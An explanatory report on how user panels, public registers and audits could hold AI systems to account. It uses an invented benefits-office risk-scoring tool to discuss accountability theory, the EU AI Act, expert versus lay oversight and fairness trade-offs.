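# Public participation in oversight of AI systems through user panels and public documentation

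## What are user panels and public documentation, and how could they hold an AI system to account?

User panels and public documentation let people without professional training in AI, law or auditing help check AI systems. A user panel is a group of such people who examine a system and report their conclusions. Members may take part as users of the system, as people it affects, or simply as citizens. Public documentation consists of records about a system that anyone can read without asking permission. It includes algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithms an authority uses, and the model cards and system cards in which AI developers describe their products' uses, tests and known faults. In either case, the organisation under review is the operator, meaning the company or public body that builds or uses the system and is answerable for it.

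An invented example shows where user panels and public documentation might help. Suppose a city's benefits office receives 10,000 applications for housing support a year and buys a tool that gives each one a risk score. The supplier trained the tool on the office's past investigations. The 800 applications with the highest scores go to an investigator, who asks for bank statements and may hold back the payment until they arrive. Investigators find a mistake or a false statement in 200 of the 800. About 500 of the 10,000 applications contain one, so a flagged application is five times as likely as an average one to be faulty. The other 600 flagged households have done nothing wrong, but they receive a letter that does not mention a score, and some of them wait weeks for their rent money.

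Several people and institutions can already check this tool. The supplier's engineers can measure how well the scores predict the results of investigations, and the office's managers can compare the money recovered with the cost of the contract. A caseworker sees one file at a time. The office may hire a consultant, but it can keep the report to itself. A data protection authority or a public auditor can demand documents if it has the staff and a reason to look. A court can examine the tool if an applicant sues, but few will sue over a tool they have never heard of. Most residents, including benefit applicants, have no part in these checks.

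A panel of fifteen residents, several of whom have claimed benefits, could spend a few days with the office's staff, read anonymised files and ask why the tool flagged each case. They might notice that people on irregular shifts correct their income statement almost every month and that each correction raises the score, or that the letter gives applicants ten days to supply a document that banks take three weeks to send. Testing how well the scores predict errors would reveal neither problem. A public record, such as an entry in the city's algorithm register, would reach people who never attend a meeting. It could state what the tool is for, who supplied it, which data it uses, how many flags proved unfounded and where to complain. An applicant's adviser could then discover that a score prompted the letter, and a journalist could ask why three in four flags proved unfounded.

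### Oversight of a system and oversight of a decision

Oversight of an AI system means watching how it works in use, checking it and its operator against some standard, and having a way to get faults corrected. Much of AI law and policy uses "human oversight" more narrowly, to mean a staff member supervising the system's individual outputs. For example, *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's published text, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output in a particular situation, and to stop the system. These rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's third annex, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated 2026).

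Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, uses "human oversight" to mean human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Green distinguishes this from the broader governance of algorithms by people's councils and public task forces, and proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, with evidence that any human supervision it relies on works. It would then publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

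When an investigator in the benefits office reads a flagged file and closes the case, that human oversight helps one household. But the investigator cannot tell from a single file that the tool flags shift workers at twice the rate of everyone else, and has no authority to change the threshold or cancel the contract. Those problems require institutional review, in which reviewers examine many cases together, along with the rules and staff around the tool, and can question whether the office should have the tool at all. User panels and public records are part of institutional review.

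They also differ from product research. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* lists five common reasons developers engage the public: studying a market, collecting data, looking for risks and failures, testing the user's experience, and oversight. It uses "oversight" to mean that people outside the product team monitor a system already in use, and gives community panels as one example. A focus group on the benefits tool might help the supplier redesign the investigator's screen, while an oversight panel could recommend that the office stop using the tool.

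### Accountability as a relation

Whether a panel or a record can hold the office to account depends on what accountability means, and in political speech the word can mean almost any kind of good conduct. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition also suits AI systems well.

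It can be hard even to identify the actor who should answer for a decision. The benefits office may blame the supplier for the score, while the supplier points out that the office chose the threshold. Bovens describes this as the problem of many hands. One remedy is to hold the whole organisation answerable, without first working out which official did what.

Theorists disagree about whether the last element is necessary. Some would count reporting and debate as accountability even where they can have no consequences. Bovens requires at least the possibility of sanctions, because without it the actor is only supplying information. The forum need not actually impose a sanction, and the sanction need not be formal. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people, and bad publicity can damage an official's career. Bovens therefore prefers the broader word "consequences".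 These may also come from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

Applied to the benefits tool, the relation breaks down as follows.

| Step | User panel | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A definite audience for the office's account, provided the office agrees to appear | A written account, addressed to nobody in particular |
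| Questioning | Questions to staff, with follow-up questions when an answer is vague | None directly, though readers can use it to work out what to ask |
| Judgement | A collective conclusion, usually with recommendations | None, though readers can form their own |
| Consequences | None by itself | None by itself |

A public record on its own is therefore a form of transparency. Bovens regards open government as a very important prerequisite for accountability because forums need information. But publication does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine what the operator has published. Consultation also falls short, because it feeds views into a decision beforehand, whereas accountability looks back at what the actor did. A panel that comments on the plan to buy the benefits tool takes part in policy making. If the same panel returns a year later with a right to ask what happened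 to the 600 households, it comes much closer to being a forum. Bovens discusses public reports and public panels directly and leaves open how far they amount to full accountability, because they often lack the possibility of judgement and sanctions.

The office can thank the panel, file the report and change nothing. It can leave an embarrassing register entry online for years if nobody with power over the office reads it. Consequences have to come from a city council that controls the budget, a regulator, a court, the voters or, where the operator is a company, customers who can leave. A duty to respond is an intermediate arrangement in which a promise or a law binds the operator to answer each recommendation publicly and with reasons. The office can still refuse, but it has to do so publicly, which gives the council and the press a stated position to challenge.

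### Users, decision subjects and citizens

"The public" includes at least three groups. The users of the benefits tool are the investigators who work with its scores. Its decision subjects, the people it helps to make decisions about, are the applicants, who never use the tool and may not know that it exists. Citizens pay for the office and have an interest in how it treats people, whether or not they ever apply. With a chatbot, the first two groups can overlap, since a bad answer often harms the person using it. Even then, people may not know that they are decision subjects. Partnership on AI describes a customer who contacts a support service without realising that an AI is making decisions that could deny them help.

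These groups can look at the same figures and want different things. Investigators may be content with the tool, because one flagged file in four is faulty, against one in twenty if they picked files at random. Applicants have more reason to care about the 600 households wrongly flagged, and about whether they are told their score and can contest it. Other citizens may ask about the 300 faulty applications that the tool missed, or about the price of the contract. Some of these wishes conflict, because raising the score needed for a flag would spare some of the 600 households but let more faulty applications through.

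Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe a sharper version of the conflict in policing, where companies that make algorithms naturally put the needs of their police users first, while the policed community may have quite different expectations. They argue that checks run from inside an organisation tend to overlook these affected non-users. Outside checks do not produce a single public view, however. Bovens notes that public bodies answer to several forums at once, which have their own criteria and are likely to reach different judgements. A panel of investigators and a panel of applicants could both review the benefits tool carefully and honestly and still disagree about it. Two applicants could also disagree, if one has waited for rent money and the other thinks the office checks too little.

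### How panels and records relate to audits

The most familiar way to check an AI system is an audit, a structured assessment against stated criteria. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the operator. Internal teams conduct first-party audits, contractors conduct second-party audits, and outsiders who have no contract with the operator conduct third-party audits. For the benefits tool, the auditors could be the office's data analysts, a consultancy the office hires, and a university group or newspaper working from documents it has obtained.

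Choosing who audits an AI system usually involves a trade-off between access and independence. Internal auditors can in theory see the most and are well placed to get a fault repaired, but operators seldom publish their findings. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient, but they may lack the data to judge the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes to avoid this trade-off at the companies that build the most capable AI models by giving third-party auditors deep, secure access to unpublished company information.

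Usage of the labels varies. Raji and colleagues reserve "second party" for the other side of a contract, such as a public body checking a product it is buying, or for an auditor that body hires. They use "third party" for an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit, and note that investigations by journalists and academics do not conventionally count as audits. The difference can matter when a company advertises its product. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts that when pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, advertised a "third-party audit" of its product, many researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors. Knowing who paid for an audit is useful, whatever its label.

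An audit compares a system's behaviour with existing expectations, and Raji and colleagues observe that its scope does not always allow a broader view of the system's effects. A panel can consider what those expectations ought to be. For example, an auditor can establish whether the benefits tool flags tenants of different nationalities at equal rates, but residents don't need auditing skills to have a considered view on whether a family should go without rent money during an investigation. An impact assessment, a written study of whom a system may harm and how, comes closer to addressing that question, though the operator often writes it. A panel is no more independent than a contractor if the operator picks the members, supplies all their information and pays them.

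### Degrees of participation

Participants' power is usually measured on the ladder that Sherry Arnstein (1969) set out in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, using examples from American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes. On the lowest two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to "educate" or "cure" the participants. Arnstein calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because citizens may hear, speak and advise while officials keep the right to decide. Above them are partnership, in which citizens and officials negotiate and share decisions, delegated power, in which citizens hold the dominant say over a particular programme, and citizen control. A register entry for the benefits tool belongs on the rung of informing. A panel that only advises the office is at consultation or placation, and a panel whose agreement the office needed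 before renewing the contract would have reached partnership. Arnstein accepted that informing and consulting people can be legitimate first steps, but objected when officials offered nothing more. In AI, consulting people for appearance, with no prospect that their views will alter the decision, is called participation-washing. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder is a simplification, since there might in reality be 150 rungs and neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. *To be truly participative*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, makes a simpler distinction between giving input to other people's decisions and holding binding power over how a system operates. Under a duty to respond, participants still only give input, since the operator decides, but the operator must give reasons to the people it consulted.

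## Why has oversight of AI mostly been left to experts?

Oversight of AI is technically difficult and can involve trade secrets and dangerous information. Outside participants make it slower and more expensive. Companies fear the legal consequences of what a review may find, European law requires competent overseers, and developers earn little by consulting people who are not their customers. Some of these reasons justify keeping lay people away from particular tests and documents. Others, especially fear of liability and weak commercial incentives, help explain why lay people are absent but do not justify excluding them.

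### Technical difficulty

The best argument for expert-led oversight is that the people who use a system or live with its decisions cannot see many of its faults. In the invented benefits office, 9,500 of the 10,000 applications contain no mistake, and the tool wrongly flags 600 of them. Suppose that foreign nationals submitted 2,000 of the faultless applications, and that the tool wrongly flags 9% of those (180) but only 5.6% of the other 7,500 (420). An applicant could not discover this gap from a letter, and a panel that read forty files drawn at random could not discover it either, because those files would contain only two or three wrongly flagged households on average. An analyst with the whole dataset could find it in an afternoon.

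A fault in the training data would be even harder to notice. The supplier trained the tool on past investigations, which gave no reliable results for households that nobody had investigated. If caseworkers had investigated self-employed applicants more often than others, they would have found more of those applicants' mistakes. The tool could then repeat the caseworkers' habit and still do well on a test that used the same files.

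General-purpose AI models can pose hazards that are more serious and further from ordinary experience. A chatbot might answer a million everyday questions well and still give a determined user workable instructions for making a toxin. Most users would never ask for such instructions, and few could tell whether they would work. Testing for such dangers requires chemists, security researchers and people who can examine a model's internal workings. A user panel's approval would be poor evidence that the model was safe.

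*Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) makes a more general case for expert leadership before arguing for a mixture of expert and public governance. It argues that scientific claims depend on testing rather than on agreement among people with an equal voice, as democratic decisions do. It adds that misinformation exaggerating either threats or promises can lead the public to support policies that miss the real risks. Its example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when epidemiologists' expertise took precedence over public opinion in the decision to impose lockdowns. The example supports expert leadership less than it seems to, because epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent but were not trained to judge how many weeks of lost school that was worth.

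Expertise has the same limit in AI audits. Reid Blackman, who heads the ethics consultancy Virtue, points out in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that a system cannot be fair by every measure at once, so someone must decide, on ethical grounds, which measure suits the case. A statistician can explain the options but has no special authority to choose among them. Ter-Minassian similarly answers the case for experts by arguing that many governance decisions concern effects on society that most people can understand. The essay cites courses that taught policymakers to use scientific evidence. These are encouraging, but they do not show that residents can review an AI system, and what lay reviewers detect is a separate, empirical question.

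Professional auditors also have blind spots. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports a survey of 152 people connected with AI auditing, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. More than three-quarters of the auditors checked a system's accuracy and fairness on sample data. Only about half checked whether people had a working way to report harm or appeal a decision, and 15 of 43 lacked the access they needed to people who had dealt with the system. An audit limited to sample data might well find the gap between foreign and other applicants but miss the benefits office's ten-day deadline.

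Technical difficulty is therefore a good reason to have specialists run the tests that need special skills, but a much weaker reason to let only specialists decide what to test for or how the office should respond to the results.

### Trade secrets, client confidentiality and security

A supplier that has spent years on a product has a fair interest in keeping its code from competitors. The EU's AI Act recognises this in its article on responsibilities along the supply chain, which preserves the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the July 2026 text cited here.

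Confidentiality has kept information from outside experts as well as from the public. *Who Audits the Auditors?* asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Only seven supplied any documentation, and only four linked to results. Several said that agreements with clients prevented them from sharing more. HireVue, a company that screens job candidates, required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the final report of an audit by the consultancy ORCAA. ORCAA's head, Cathy O'Neil, said that clients would not hire an auditor who demanded publication. Yet 82% of the survey's respondents wanted the law to require disclosure, either of the full audit (42%) or of key measures only (39%). Such a law would largely solve the problem O'Neil described, since clients could no longer hire a competitor who kept audits private. Publishing does not seem to have harmed auditors'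 reputations, since every individual whom more than one respondent named as "best in class" had published at least one audit.

Contractors see trade secrets after signing a confidentiality agreement, and panel members could sign one too. But an operator may doubt that it could recover much from a resident who leaked its code, whereas a consultancy that did so may lose its business. The agreement would also make it hard for the panel to tell the public what it had learned. However, a panel seldom needs to see the code. It can read the letters, the error rates and a sample of decisions, while an independent specialist inspects the protected material and answers the panel's questions about it.

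Security is a stronger reason for restricting access. If the benefits office published the exact weight of every factor in the score, dishonest applicants could see which answers to change. A full account of the prompts that got past a chatbot's safeguards would help future attackers. *Who Audits the Auditors?* accepts that competitors or malicious actors could exploit some audits if every detail became public. It mentions two possible models for disclosure, food safety audits, which are open to everyone, and the International Air Transport Association's safety audits, which are kept in a database that vetted parties can ask to access.

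Security restrictions should limit access to people who are trustworthy and need the material. Professional qualifications are a poor substitute for checking this, because an expert with bad intentions can do more damage with a dangerous document than a lay reader can. Very little information about the benefits tool's purpose, error rate or complaints procedure would help anyone attack it.

### "Competence" in the EU AI Act

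European law does not fully explain why oversight of high-risk AI has been left to experts. In Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, the word "competence" appears only in a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before an operator acts on a match, at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" must separately confirm it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if European or national law considers it disproportionate.

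The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the more general rule. Operators of high-risk systems, whom the Act calls deployers, must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them in the work. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave operators more time to comply with the high-risk rules. The amendments did not change the wording of the oversight requirement.

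Both provisions concern people who supervise a system while it is running. An investigator who decides whether to act on a flag should understand what the score means. Neither provision sets qualifications for residents who review a year's decisions or for a journalist who reads the city's register, so neither is a legal ground for excluding them.

The EU AI Act's rules for operators of high-risk systems give lay people rights to information but no role in oversight. Article 26, as adopted in 2024, requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Operators must also inform people when such a system helps to make decisions about them in the areas listed in the Act's third annex. Under Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, operators "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society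 organisations in assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights, but they don't have to. National human rights institutions in Europe, through their network ENNHRI (2025), have asked for a firmer rule, with meaningful engagement throughout the assessment. They also want the assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or to seek help from someone who does.

It was also unclear for some time what made someone competent to check AI. *Who Audits the Auditors?* found that only 7% of the auditors it surveyed used a standardised framework and set of tools. When all the respondents ranked 13 possible regulations, 75 of them put auditor accreditation last. Accreditation could raise standards, but it could also shut out the journalists, independent researchers and community groups who have exposed harmful systems without certification.

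### Whether to use an algorithm at all

Rules about competent supervisors assume that a trained person can catch a machine's mistakes. Green examined 41 laws and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared the role these policies gave supervisors with research on how people work with algorithms, and found little support for any of the three approaches.

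Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. When people do overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. London police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, and judges were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Public servants and lay people both used algorithmic advice poorly, so professional status offers limited reassurance. Green, whose evidence dates from 2021 and earlier, accepts that better design could help, for example by having officials make a preliminary judgement before they see the score.

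Even a perfect supervisor would not satisfy Green, because a supervisor only corrects inaccurate outputs, and an accurate system may still violate rights or extend surveillance. Reliable supervision could even make such a system harder to oppose. Supervision also gives senior people somebody to blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the companies that produced the system blamed its operators. Yet people well above the detective's rank had decided to use the system, which the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

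Green's proposal for public approval in advance could build on existing procedures. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to report on the proposed uses, impacts and governance of any surveillance technology. The city council discusses the report at an open meeting and then approves or rejects the proposal. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the "notice-and-comment" procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, lets anyone comment and justifies its final rule in light of the comments. Courts often check whether the agency responded to them.

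Neither procedure requires residents to test software or lets them make the decision. Elected councillors decide in Cambridge, and the agency decides under notice-and-comment. Green concedes that robust public participation in governing algorithms "remains an open challenge".

### Cost and speed

The obvious objection to Green is that democratic review is slow and costly. Ter-Minassian cites speed as one reason for experts to lead, since AI develops faster than democratic bodies deliberate and some high-stakes decisions need an immediate, informed response. The French Citizens' Convention on Climate, an assembly of 150 people chosen by lottery, met for seven sessions over several months, long enough for an AI company to release several new versions of a model.

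Participation also takes money and staff. *Who Audits the Auditors?* calls the involvement of affected people "challenging and expensive". Meredith Whittaker, who was faculty director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre on the social effects of AI, said in an interview for the paper that a town hall meeting was not enough, and that somebody often had to take the train to the people concerned and sit with them.

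How much the delay matters depends on the decision. If a software error stops everyone's rent payments, engineers should switch the benefits tool off at once, without first consulting a panel of residents. But buying the tool may take months anyway, and the office may then use it for years, so a few days of public review would add little delay. Green would apply the approval requirement only to uses whose stakes exceed some threshold. Even for those uses, delay can do harm if the new system is better than the old one and applicants have to wait for it.

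Cost is a reason to choose carefully which systems get a panel, and perhaps to send routine updates to specialists alone. Paying fifteen residents €150 a day for four days would cost the benefits office €9,000, plus staff and a facilitator. If investigating a faultless application takes three hours, investigators spend 1,800 hours a year on the 600 wrongly flagged households. A panel that removed even a tenth of those flags would save 180 hours a year. The same panel would be a waste of money for a chatbot that gives residents the library's opening hours.

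Operators also complain about the cost of experts, however. The auditors in *Who Audits the Auditors?* ranked cost as one of the two biggest barriers they faced, along with operators not wanting an audit at all.

### Fear of legal liability

Some of that reluctance comes from lawyers. Liz O'Sullivan, chief executive of the audit company Parity, said in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that legal teams often feel safer not knowing how much their models discriminate. The head of internal audit at a social media company had heard colleagues object that if they investigated their data, they would find a problem they then had to fix. Whittaker described lawyers who forbade internal audits to keep "plausible deniability around harm".

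An operator's fear of what a review might find can be realistic, since a written finding of discrimination may turn up later in a lawsuit. But that is a reason to avoid any review that leaves a record, whoever conducts it. At most, it explains why an operator that must have some review would prefer reviewers it can require to keep quiet. The operator's wish not to know is no justification to a household that lost its rent money. A law requiring audits would also make it harder for operators to remain ignorant.

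Expertise alone did not give auditors much power, and those who gained access often had little effect. Four in five auditors surveyed had recommended changes that the operator never made, and 28 of 43 could not get a commitment to fix the problems they found within a set time. The survey covered a young profession in 2022, and most respondents were in the United States.

The same auditors rarely brought affected people into their work. Nineteen of the 46 who answered the question said that involving those most at risk of harm was critical, but only two linked to a description of their methods that showed any such involvement. Client confidentiality may explain part of this difference. The survey also focused on professional auditors and did not systematically cover community-led audits, so it probably missed some of the audits in which lay people were most active. The internal auditor at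 the social media company had seen participation fail for a different reason. Many workshops had led to perhaps a few small product changes, but none had changed the model or its data.

### Commercial incentive

Commercial developers already consult people outside the company, but mainly those who may buy or use the product. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared this practice with 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and civil society groups but not companies. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended participation to share decision-making power more widely, and the same number thought it would help developers understand the setting in which people use a system. Twenty-two expected it to reveal risks, 16 to increase public understanding and trust, and 15 to make public scrutiny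 and monitoring possible.

The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking most questions about one system that each had helped to build. The most common reasons for involving others were to understand their needs (58%) or concerns (52%) and to make the system easier to use (48%). Only 11% wanted to give some control to the people the system affected. Legal compliance motivated 28%, who on average ranked it second among their reasons.

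The choice of participants followed the same pattern.

| Group outside the company | Said their system affects the group | Involved the group |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |

In a sample of 130, 58% involved typical end users and 4% (about five people) involved the general public. Statistical tests found no sign that developers were more likely to involve a group when they expected to affect it, but with so few cases the tests could easily have missed a modest difference. The gaps in the table are better evidence than these tests.

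Kallina and colleagues used a convenience sample, meaning the participants they could reach. They recruited 99 of the 130 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample was mostly male and based in the UK, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole AI industry. The invitation also mentioned stakeholder involvement, which may have attracted people who already cared about it, so practice elsewhere could be worse. The questions concerned the development of AI systems, and overseeing a finished product is only one part of that.

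Timing limited what participants could change. Prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%) were the most common methods, and both usually come after the developer has settled what the system is for. The researchers also interviewed ten respondents for about an hour each, and eight said that most outside involvement came late. None described a system whose purpose the developers had worked out with its intended users or other affected people. Nearly all said that managers or a client's managers had set the purpose.

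Survey respondents most often named the development team (44%), senior executives (35%) and the legal department (35%) as the people who decided whom to involve. Only 14% named someone responsible for ethics. Eight of the ten interviewees saw a possible conflict between their company's commercial interests and what participants might tell it, and seven thought the findings might contradict the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One interviewee had felt pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", and had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group only to find that management cared about them solely as a source of bad publicity.

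A company can reasonably spend more of its research budget on customers than on strangers, and competition gives it a reason to listen when customers complain. This defence does not cover people who have no choice about the system. An applicant for housing support cannot go to another benefits office, and the system supplier's customer is the office, not the applicant. Kallina and colleagues doubt that companies will correct this by themselves and propose using the law to change their incentives. For example, a compulsory impact assessment at the start of a project could require the developer to report how affected communities helped decide the system's purpose.

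## What are the arguments for involving the public, and how strong are they?

Developers seldom consult people who are not their customers, so a law requiring them to would need a good justification. Advocates of public involvement make four arguments: lay people know things that experts do not, some of the decisions depend on values, people should have a say in what affects them, and lay people do not depend on the operator for work. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms for Including Publics in Administrative Governance*, treat versions of three of these as recognised purposes of public participation in American regulation. Participation is meant to improve policies by bringing in wider experience, make an agency's actions more legitimate, and help prevent capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator.

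The arguments support choosing different reviewers, because a resident who has dealt with the benefits office's letters for years may be quite unlike the typical city resident, who may never have received one.

### Knowledge

1. People who live with a system learn things about it that its makers do not know.
2. Some of those things bear on whether the system works.
3. The makers cannot easily find them out in another way.
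4. Therefore, a review that leaves these people out will miss faults that it could have found.

The best-known case comes from medicine. Steven Epstein's *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) describes how American AIDS activists changed clinical trials of AIDS drugs. Researchers wanted clean data, so they turned away patients who had taken certain other drugs or whose test results fell outside a set range, and sometimes threatened to expel participants who took other medicines without permission. But the patients had a fatal disease and wanted treatment, and the rules ended up making the data less reliable. According to the activists, some patients lied to get into a trial, others secretly broke its rules, and some trials offered such unattractive options that they could not recruit enough people. Terry Sutton, who risked going blind from an eye infection, could not join one trial because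 he had already taken another drug for the infection. His roommate was putting off treatment altogether to remain a "pure subject" for a better trial later.

Researchers would have struggled to learn this by asking, since patients who break a trial's rules have good reason to hide it from the people who can expel them. The activists' remedy already existed. Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups of patients, from "pragmatic" ones, which accept the untidiness of ordinary practice. The activists argued for pragmatic trials and found allies among doctors and biostatisticians. They won broader entry criteria, more varied participants and permission to take other medicines during a trial. They also gained full votes on the National Institutes of Health committees that oversaw the development of AIDS drugs, and seats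 at advisory meetings of the FDA, the drug regulator. The FDA now has a standing programme for patients.

Something similar can happen with automated welfare systems. Michele Gilman's *Democratizing AI*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, describes Joe Clark, who lost a food service job during the pandemic and applied for unemployment insurance. The state's website required him to upload proof of identity, but it did not fully work on smartphones, which about a third of low-income people use to get online. An accuracy test would not count Clark's case as an error if he never managed to submit a complete application.

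The makers of a system might misjudge the views of the people it affects if they only imagine them. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, tested how well people predict the views of others in three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In two of the studies, welfare claimants and non-claimants rated from 0 to 100 whether a public servant or a faster but less accurate AI should decide welfare claims. Some answered for themselves, while others predicted the opposite group's answers. Claimants were more reluctant to accept the AI. In the British study, which paid participants for accurate predictions, claimants' predictions were off by only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 4.2 points. The groups' own answers differed by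 only 5.7 points on average, so non-claimants had accounted for roughly a quarter of the difference. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits, did not detectably improve non-claimants' predictions.

When Americans in the third study chose between pairs of AI programs, claimants gave speed only about half the weight that non-claimants gave it, though an outsider might expect people who are short of money to care most about speed. These gaps in preferences are small and do not prove that claimants would find faults in a particular tool, but they show that even well-motivated outsiders can misjudge claimants.

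Critics of this argument object that lay people lack expertise. Someone who suffers from a system's effects may blame the wrong cause, and an applicant cannot tell from a letter that a tool wrongly flags foreign nationals more often than everyone else. The activists Epstein describes also made mistakes. Mark Harrington, a leading member of ACT UP, had studied German art and film. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first lecture to researchers contained errors for which he would have punished a medical student.

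Harrington learned the subject, and his list of words he did not understand grew into a fifty-page glossary for other activists. Richman came to regard him as an important contributor. But few people can study a subject for years. Also, as the leading activists mastered the researchers' language, some adopted the fastidious view of trials that they had once opposed, and these "lay experts" grew distant from the rest of the movement.

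A panel that meets for only four days can answer the objection that its members lack expertise by dividing the work with specialists. Members can describe what happened to them even if they are wrong about why, and specialists can test the explanation. Gilman cites studies of environmental programmes in which giving affected communities their own technical advisers led to better decisions. Cohen and colleagues, who want more public participation, also warn that a reflexive distrust of specialists would seriously endanger public welfare. The argument that the public has useful knowledge is strong for faults that people encounter in daily life and weak for statistical ones. Experimenters can test it directly by comparing what lay and expert reviewers notice.

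AIDS activists also had power that most people subject to AI decisions lack. Researchers needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules, and activists could gather more than a thousand demonstrators outside an agency. A benefits tool will score applicants whether or not they cooperate, so the office using it can more easily ignore what they know, even though their knowledge may be just as good.

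### Value choices

1. An AI system that makes mistakes distributes them among people, and its operator can choose between distributions.
2. Measurement can reveal who bears the mistakes under each setting, but not which setting is right.
3. Technical training gives nobody special authority over that last question.
4. Therefore, operators should not leave it to technical experts alone.

To illustrate such a choice, suppose another benefits office uses a tool only on applications its staff already doubt, so wrongful claims are common. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 applicants. Group A has submitted 500 wrongful claims and Group B has submitted 200. In both groups, the tool catches 80% of the wrongful claims, and 80% of its flags are correct.

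In Group A it therefore catches 400 wrongful claims. These are 80% of its 500 flags, so the other 100 fall on honest applicants. In Group B it catches 160 wrongful claims and wrongly flags 40 honest applicants. Group A has 500 honest applicants and Group B has 800, so an honest applicant's risk of a wrongful flag is 20% in Group A and 5% in Group B.

Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the identity behind these figures:

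FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest applicants whom the tool flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of wrongful claims it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are right, and p is the share of all claims that are wrongful. The tool correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of all claims. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, which here means one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the wrong flags as a share of all claims, and dividing by the honest share, 1 − p, gives the identity FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR). The result is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in Group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 in Group B. Only the first factor differs between the groups, and it depends entirely on how common wrongful claims are.

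The office could make the risk to honest applicants equal, but only by giving up another equality.

| Setting | Honest applicants wrongly flagged | Wrongful claims caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A: 100 of 500 (20%); B: 40 of 800 (5%) | A: 80%; B: 80% | A: 80%; B: 80% |
| Fewer flags in Group A | A: 25 of 500 (5%); B: 40 of 800 (5%) | A: 20%; B: 80% | A: 80%; B: 80% |
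| Less reliable flags in Group B | A: 100 of 500 (20%); B: 160 of 800 (20%) | A: 80%; B: 80% | A: 80%; B: 50% |

Adjusting a threshold would usually change several of these figures at once. But no useful threshold can make all three equal across groups if the tool makes mistakes and wrongful claims are more common in one group.

The same arithmetic lay behind a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found support for both claims. Within two years, 51% of the black defendants had reoffended, against 39% of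 the white ones, so ratings that were equally reliable for both groups had to produce different error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Of the people who receive a score of, say, 30%, about 30% in each group should turn out to have the property that the tool predicts.
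- People who have that property should receive the same average score in both groups.
- People who lack it should also receive the same average score in both groups.

The three conditions can all hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the property is equally common in both groups. Even coming close to meeting all three requires being near one of those cases. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so it would still apply if an office returned the work to caseworkers.

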